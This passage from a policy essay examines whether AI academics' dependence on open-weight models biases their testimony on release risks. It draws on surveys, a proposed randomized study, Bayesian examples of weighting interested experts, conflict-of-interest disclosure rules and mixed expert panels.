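*Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (Lee, Puerto and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to comparing AI researchers' resources with their opinions. It reports a July 2021 survey of 312 people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. Nearly three quarters were students or academics, and about a quarter worked in industry. Of the 229 people who estimated how many GPUs they could use, 15 had access to more than 100 each, and together they accounted for 85.6% of the total. Among all respondents, 57.4% had been unable to run an important experiment in the previous year because they lacked computing resources.

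Lee and colleagues found no significant differences in answers by seniority and few by sector, which gives little sign that researchers with few GPUs, who might need open models more, think very differently from those with many. Students were significantly more likely than researchers at large companies to lack the computing to reproduce earlier results. But all groups gave similar answers when asked whether their work would benefit if developers released small versions of their models alongside large ones, and 75.6% overall said yes. Apparently even researchers with plenty of hardware want other people's models, so a survey that used GPUs as a stand-in for dependence on open weights would miss many people who depend on them.

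Lee and colleagues asked about one possible harm, the environmental footprint of NLP research, but not about the dangers of releasing models. Respondents at large companies tended to be less worried about the footprint than people in every other group. Motivated reasoning could explain this, since their employers probably use the most computing. But they might also have known more about how efficient their data centres were, or people who worry about the climate might avoid such jobs. The difference wasn't statistically significant, though with only about 77 industry respondents, split between large and small companies, only a big difference would have been.

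The survey gives somewhat better evidence for the norms of the field. It found that 59.3% of respondents wanted conferences to put a visible label on papers that release a model, and 50.6% wanted reviewers to reward those papers. In 12 written comments, respondents suggested that publication should depend on releasing materials such as code and models. In 2022, the year after the survey, one leading conference introduced badges for sharing and gave out 98 for trained models. A young researcher in this field could come to see release as part of good conduct long before thinking about misuse. But the survey took place more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, and the respondents were thinking about reproducible science. Someone who wanted a badge for sharing a small translation model in 2021 might well oppose releasing a model that writes working exploits.

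Some evidence also points against selection, at least in the choice of model. Dunivin found that scientists pick open models mostly based on what is available where they work, which suggests that few of them start out convinced that openness is safe. Selection could still happen earlier, when students decide which field to enter.

### Researchers who need the weights and still favour limits

Some people who rely on open weights want to restrict them. Dan Hendrycks, for example, has helped develop safeguards for open-weight models, which requires access to the weights, but he also wants countries to keep models with expert virology skills closed. Several academics who study how easily users can remove safeguards also consider the release of more capable models a serious risk, as the 2026 paper on open problems in risk management shows.

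These cases are evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that anyone who needs open models will deny they are dangerous. They also fit the idea that knowledge can make people more worried, since these researchers have seen safeguards fail. However, safety researchers have interests on both sides. A ban would take away the models they study, but their work attracts more money and attention when governments take the risks seriously.

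A few researchers who depend on open models but worry about their risks can't show that dependence has no effect on average. Suppose that researchers rate the danger of a release from 0 to 100, that their ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 25 points, and that dependence lowers everyone's rating by 5. A randomly chosen dependent researcher would still be more worried than a randomly chosen independent one about 44% of the time. There would be thousands of worried users of open models, all of whom would have been slightly more worried without the dependence. Likewise, if a professor needs open weights and plays down the risks, that doesn't show that the need is the cause.

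### Estimating a risk and deciding whether to accept it

Dependence on open models could change a researcher's estimate of the risk or how much risk the researcher will accept. Someone who only compares expected harm with benefit will support a model's release if its benefit, *B*, is greater than *p* × *H*, where *p* is the added chance of a major attack and *H* is the harm from such an attack.

Suppose the probability of harm, *p*, is 1% and the size of the harm, *H*, is 1,000 units, so the expected harm is 10. A researcher who puts the benefit of release at 8 will oppose it. If needing the model leads them to put the benefit at 12 instead, they will support release, although they still think the danger is just as great. They will also support it if they keep the benefit at 8 but persuade themselves that *p* is only 0.7%, because the expected harm is then 7.

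Only the second change is a factual mistake. The first may be reasonable, because someone who uses open weights every day may know of benefits that other people overlook. It becomes self-serving if the researcher treats the loss of their own project as a loss to science as a whole. A motive can also affect how much proof a researcher demands. Two people may agree that nobody knows *p* within a factor of ten, but the one who needs the model may be quicker to say that governments shouldn't act on such poor evidence.

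Studies of sponsored research suggest that sponsorship biases interpretation more easily than measurement. Lundh and colleagues found that conclusions agreed with results less often in sponsored studies than in others. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* reviewed animal experiments on statins, which are drugs that lower cholesterol. Although the industry-sponsored studies found the drugs less effective, 18 of the 19 drew conclusions in the drug's favour, compared with 21 of the 28 others. With so few studies, the difference in conclusions could be due to chance. If dependence on open weights has a similar effect, academics' measurements of what a model can do would be fairly trustworthy, but their judgments about whether the added risk is "low" or "acceptable" would be biased.

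### A study that could settle the question

Showing the same evidence about risk to researchers with different access to computing would be a good start. But researchers with few GPUs may already think differently from those with many, so a difference in their judgments might not come from their dependence on open models. A better study would vary the researchers' stake in open models and keep everything else the same, as Kunda tried to do with caffeine.

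Suppose a team recruits academics whose current projects would stop without open weights. They all read the same account of an experiment on whether a new open model helps novices with dangerous laboratory work. The team then tells a random half that the government is considering restricting access to the weights but exempting universities, and the other half that the restriction would cover universities too. Everyone rates the experiment's methods and estimates the chance of a serious attack if the developer publishes the model. On a separate page, they say whether they would allow publication.

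Because the team assigns the halves at random, they should have the same knowledge, colleagues and earlier opinions on average. If the people who would lose the weights give lower estimates of the danger, motivated reasoning is the natural explanation. If both halves give the same estimates but differ on whether to allow the release, the stake has affected only how they balance harms and benefits. Some difference in that balance would be sensible, since a limit that takes weights away from universities does more harm than one that doesn't.

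Each half would need about 400 people. Adding academics who don't use open weights, as Kunda did with men, would show whether the effect depends on personal need. That would take about 3,200 people in total, because comparing two differences requires a larger sample than measuring one. The UCL survey had more respondents than that, so this is feasible, but would be a large project.

A questionnaire about an imaginary policy could miss a real effect, because such a policy matters much less than a real threat to someone's thesis. Funders could create a real stake by awarding computing resources. Awarding only GPUs would have an ambiguous effect, because a laboratory might use them to stop relying on companies' models or to run larger ones. A funder could instead use a lottery to give some applicants GPU time and others API credits of the same value. The first group would probably turn to open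 weights and the second to closed models. The team would ask applicants to estimate the risks before the lottery, the day after the result and a year later. A drop the day after would suggest motivated reasoning, since nobody would have used the award yet. Changes that appeared only after months of work would be more consistent with learning, especially if the researchers' forecasts also became more accurate.

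Following academics who move to companies would be cheaper, since the team would only need to ask them the same questions before and after the move. The team would have to compare those who join a developer of open models with those who join a developer of closed ones. The results would be harder to interpret, because a new job brings a salary, shares and colleagues as well as better computers, and because people's views influence which employer they choose.

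Researchers could also test whether dependence changes academics' views of the risks when OpenAI withdraws from fine-tuning on 6 January 2027, because some academics will have to switch to open weights on a date they didn't choose. There may be too few of them for a firm answer, since researchers have rarely used the service. A team that wants to record their views before the switch has about a month left to do so.

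## How should academics' testimony on release be weighed?

Nobody has run such a study yet, so when a professor tells a committee that a model is safe to release, the committee can't know whether needing the model has influenced the professor's judgment. It can still check the professor's argument. Where it has to rely on the professor's word, it can ask how often people in the same position would call a dangerous model safe.

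### Checking an argument and trusting a person

Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. In July 2026 Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a researcher who had advised the Biden White House on technology, said that losing access to all the Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) also gives his reason, that researchers can modify and study open-weight models more freely than closed ones. He would lose from a ban, and said so, but his reason is true no matter who gives it, and anyone who has used both kinds of model can confirm it.

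Other claims are much harder for an outsider to check. If a professor says that a new model adds little to the danger of a biological attack, an official checking the claim would have to understand the experiments, know which ones the professor left out, and judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman calls such claims esoteric. He lists five things a layperson can use to choose between experts who disagree: their arguments, how many other experts agree with each, what others think of their competence, their interests and biases, and their past record.

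A track record of academics' predictions about open models would be very useful, but nobody seems to have kept one. Experts' interests are easier to find out, and Goldman considers them legitimate evidence, especially when only one of two experts has something to gain. If one expert rebuts all of the other's objections and the other can't do the same, officials have some evidence of who knows more, even if they can't follow the details. Goldman warns that a quick, polished speaker can give the same impression, so written replies are probably a better test than a live hearing.

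### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented because nobody has measured how often experts are right about open releases. Suppose an official thinks a release is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and then hears from one expert.

| | Disinterested expert | Interested expert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calls a safe release "safe" | 80% of the time | 90% of the time |
| Calls a dangerous release "safe" | 20% of the time | 60% of the time |
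| Chance of safety after the expert says "safe" | 80% | 60% |
| Chance of danger after the expert says "dangerous" | 80% | 80% |

The last two rows can be worked out from a hypothetical 100 safe releases and 100 dangerous ones. The disinterested expert calls 80 of the safe releases and 20 of the dangerous ones safe, so 80 of those 100 "safe" verdicts are right. The interested expert calls 90 of the safe releases and 60 of the dangerous ones safe, so only 90 of 150 "safe" verdicts, or 60%, are right. That is still higher than the 50% the official started with, so the interested expert's testimony has some value.

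A warning from the interested expert is much stronger evidence. This expert warns about 40 of the dangerous releases and only 10 of the safe ones, so a warning raises the chance of danger to 80%, as high as after a warning from the disinterested expert. A sincere expert who reads vague evidence hopefully would produce the same figures, so none of this assumes that anyone is lying.

The example probably exaggerates the discount that most academics deserve. In *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025) described research findings to economists and members of the American public, then revealed a conflict of interest and asked how much it changed their trust. From the answers, the team calculated that a conflict reduced how far a paper could move a reader's beliefs by 39% on average. In the example, the disinterested expert moves the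 official by 30 percentage points and the interested one by only 10, a discount of 67%. A 39% discount would leave the official's estimate of the chance of safety at about 68%.

The discount ranged from 58%, when a company supplied the data and could review the results, to 13%, when the author had only published similar findings before. An academic who downloads an open model is closer to the second case. But the survey measured how biased people think economists are, so it is only a rough guide to how biased AI researchers actually are.

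### Why signatures don't add up

Open letters encourage officials to count signatures. If five experts with a stake in release all said "safe", and each had judged the evidence separately, the chance of safety in the example would rise to 88%, because each verdict multiplies the odds by 1.5 (90% divided by 60%) and five multiply them by about 7.6.

But people who share a stake may make the same mistake for the same reason. Suppose that half the time the evidence is vague enough for anyone who needs the model to find it reassuring, and all five say "safe" whatever the truth. The other half of the time, each judges separately and as well as the disinterested expert. Each of them would still have the rates in the table. But all five would call a safe release safe 66% of the time and a dangerous one safe 50% of the time, so after a unanimous "safe" verdict the chance that the release is safe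 would be only 57%, slightly lower than after a single "safe" verdict. Five people who judge separately will often disagree, so complete agreement suggests that their shared interest decided the answer.

Goldman makes the related argument that when experts copy each other, a second expert's agreement adds nothing if that expert would be just as likely to agree with the first when the claim was false. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that the principle isn't generally true and that Goldman's proof relies on an illegitimate assumption, though he accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea. Scientists rarely follow each other blindly, so officials should usually give a second signature some weight, and more if the signatory has done separate experiments or has a different stake.

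A letter also doesn't show who refused to sign. A thousand signatories would be only about 1% of the nearly 100,000 researchers the UCL team invited to its survey, so even an unpopular view could attract that many.

### Which claims academics know most about

A professor who testifies about open weights usually makes several claims at once, and they deserve different amounts of trust.

Academics know best which research needs model weights, but they also gain the most from exaggerating that need. An official can easily test their claims by asking them to name a specific experiment and say whether an API would have been enough. Miller and colleagues applied the same test to hundreds of papers by reading their methods. Computer scientists are also well placed to say how easily someone can remove a model's safeguards, and other laboratories can repeat their tests.

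Their authority is much weaker on biological misuse. A machine-learning professor can measure how well a model answers questions about viruses, but whether a novice could then grow a virus depends on laboratory skills, materials and equipment, which virologists and biosecurity specialists know far more about. Many virologists are academics too, but few need model weights for their work, so they have more relevant knowledge and less at stake. In cybersecurity, academics know a lot about software flaws, but the companies that clean up after attacks and the agencies that track criminal groups know more about what attackers do.

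Expertise can't settle how much risk a society should accept in return for better research, so a professor's opinion on that is worth as much as any other citizen's. Officials should therefore ask witnesses to estimate the danger and to say separately whether they would allow the release. An academic who answers only the second question may be stating a preference rather than a finding.

### What the other parties stand to gain

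Officials also hear from companies and campaign groups, and most of the companies have far more money at risk than a professor does.

| Party | Possible gains from open release | Possible gains from limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Academics who need weights | Models to study, publications, cheaper teaching | More demand for research on risks |
| Sellers of closed models | Ideas and tools to build on | Fewer free competitors |
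| Chip makers | More customers who run their own models | Few |
| Hosting companies | Models to rent out without paying to train them | Few |
| Safety organisations | Models to test | More influence and funding |

The test for academics applies equally to companies. In July Anthropic was heading for a stock-market listing that might value it at a trillion dollars. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, went against the company's apparent interest when he opposed a ban on open-weight models. His doubts that openness favours defenders suit Anthropic, so they need more independent support. Nobody outside the company can verify his statement that protection from competition was never his goal, but officials can weigh both positions without knowing whether it is true.

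Testimony that appears to go against a company's interest may serve another of its interests. Google and OpenAI signed July's letter defending open weights even though, as Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) notes, they still depend on closed models. But Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, suggests that OpenAI may be worried about the government dictating which models companies can offer. OpenAI also has an open model of its own. Officials should look for such interests before they treat a company's support for openness as a sacrifice.

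Most other signatories have more obvious interests. Forlini points out that people who run open models could become Nvidia's main customers if the leading laboratories switch to their own chips. Replit builds products on other companies' models, and its president told her that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure". Microsoft's published list of signatories also includes hosting companies, such as Together AI and Fireworks AI, and investors in AI companies, such as Andreessen Horowitz.

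Some academics share these commercial interests because technology companies fund their research or employ them part-time. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, found that more than a third of the language-technology papers from 2024 had at least one author with a company affiliation. They count every such paper as having a conflict of interest, but stress that having a conflict doesn't mean acting on it.

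An undisclosed tie can mislead officials even if the argument is sound. In 2024, seventeen authors published an article arguing that AI risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments commit to strong measures. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that five of them had company affiliations the article didn't disclose. The five included a vice president at Meta and co-founders of Together AI, Databricks and Probabl, all companies that signed the letter two years later. The authors later added a note that several of them had unlisted affiliations, but didn't name the companies. Officials should still consider the argument on its merits, but they can't treat the article as the view of seventeen people with nothing to gain. Casper and Krueger have a stake too, because they work on AI risk, and governments that worry more about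 it will probably spend more on such research.

Safety organisations deserve the same scrutiny. Goldman warns that a research community may exaggerate the strength of its evidence to win funding, especially when it speaks to outsiders. He was writing about science in general, and nobody seems to have measured whether AI safety groups do this. But a group whose donors care about catastrophic risk has an obvious incentive to report it. If such a group tested a new open model and reported that it added no danger, that finding should therefore carry more weight than another warning.

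### What witnesses and authors have to disclose

Current disclosure rules cover money much better than dependence on open models. NeurIPS's *Funding Transparency Statement* requires authors whose papers are accepted to list third-party support from the previous 36 months, including computing hardware and cloud services, and any financial ties, however small, to relevant companies. It doesn't mention models that anyone can download. A student would have to declare a few hundred dollars of cloud credits, but not that their whole thesis depends on Qwen.

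ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* is broader, since it covers "financial or other substantive conflicts of interest". Only a few senior organisers see the declaration during review, and the final paper includes a brief statement. Dependence on a free model might count as a substantive conflict, but ICML's example is industry funding for work that evaluates the funder's product. According to Bosten and Kleinberg, the main language-technology conferences did not require a conflict statement in early 2025.

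Journals have somewhat wider rules. Springer's *Competing Interests* covers research support such as equipment and supplies. The European Association of Science Editors' *Declaration of competing interests* form goes further, covering materials, gifts, services and non-financial interests. A careful author could list a free model on that form, though few would think to do so.

Officials most need to know about academics' interests at hearings. The U.S. House of Representatives uses a form to ask non-government witnesses about federal grants and payments from foreign governments. In January 2021 it also began asking whether a witness has a fiduciary role, such as a directorship, in an organisation with a financial interest in the subject. Responsible Statecraft (2021) adds that withholding the required information is a federal crime. None of these questions clearly covers a professor's research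 grant from Nvidia, let alone reliance on a free model from Alibaba.

It would be useful to ask academic witnesses whether the proposal being discussed would stop their current work, how long they would need to switch to another model, and which companies have given them money, hardware or credits. Asking whether they use open models would achieve little, because most AI academics would say yes. AI conferences could easily collect some of this information. NeurIPS already asks authors to report the computing they used and keeps the answers out of the review, according to its *Main Track Handbook* (2026), so it could add a question about models.

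Voluntary disclosure of industry ties works badly. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 articles on social media in leading journals and searched public records for their authors' links to Meta, Google, Microsoft and X. About half of the articles had a link recent enough to disclose, but only 20% disclosed one. Of the articles that declared no competing interests, 42% had such a link. Officials can't rely on background checks either, because when the team compared journal editors' CVs with public records, only 14% of the years of company funding appeared in those records. The study covers a different field, but AI academics take money from some of the same companies.

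Disclosing a stake also doesn't remove it. Barrios and colleagues conclude that disclosure isn't enough, and only 2% of the economists they surveyed thought their profession disclosed its conflicts of interest properly.

### Mixed panels and smaller stakes

Another remedy is to hear from people with opposing stakes. Suppose the interested expert from the example sits on a panel with a safety researcher who has the opposite bias, calling 90% of dangerous releases dangerous but also 60% of safe ones. If the expert says "safe" and the researcher says "dangerous", their verdicts cancel out and the official is back at 50%. If both say "safe", the chance of safety rises to 86%, higher than after a verdict from one disinterested expert. The 2026 paper on unsolved problems in open-weight safety is valuable for this reason, because defenders of open release wrote it jointly with people who want limits.

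Panel members should write down their estimates before they meet, because their judgments are no longer independent once they have heard each other. A panel also needs some members with relevant knowledge and little to gain, such as virologists who don't use open weights. Otherwise, two equal camps could make a question look evenly balanced when nearly all the evidence supports one side.

Governments can also reduce what academics would lose from a limit on release by providing public computing and remote access to models' internals, although researchers who depend on a government's computers may hesitate to criticise that government. A much cheaper step is for officials to ask academics, "If researchers kept their access to the weights, would you still want everyone else to have them?" A professor who says no has separated the needs of research from the case for public release, while one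 who says yes must give reasons that don't depend on those needs.

### Would this leave the field to companies?

One objection to discounting academics as just another interest group is that officials may end up listening to whoever speaks most often, which could let companies control the debate. Companies can afford lobbyists, and they dominated July's letter. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that social media research with industry ties already gets about twice as much attention as independent work, and that policy documents cite it more often.

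But officials who apply the same test to everyone will discount companies more. A company witness might call 95% of safe releases safe, but also 85% of dangerous ones. If officials start out thinking a release has a 50% chance of being safe, hearing this witness call it safe should raise that to only 53%, compared with 60% for the interested academic. Discounting consistently therefore gives academics more weight relative to companies. It also doesn't require anyone to stay away from industry. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, want much stricter disclosure but reject an absolute firewall between companies and universities, because working together gives academics data they couldn't otherwise get.

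The objection is stronger if officials discount only the people who admit to a stake. A professor who says that a ban would end their project would then lose influence to one who keeps quiet about a similar stake. Everyone who testifies, including company staff and safety campaigners, should therefore have to answer the same questions about what they stand to gain or lose.
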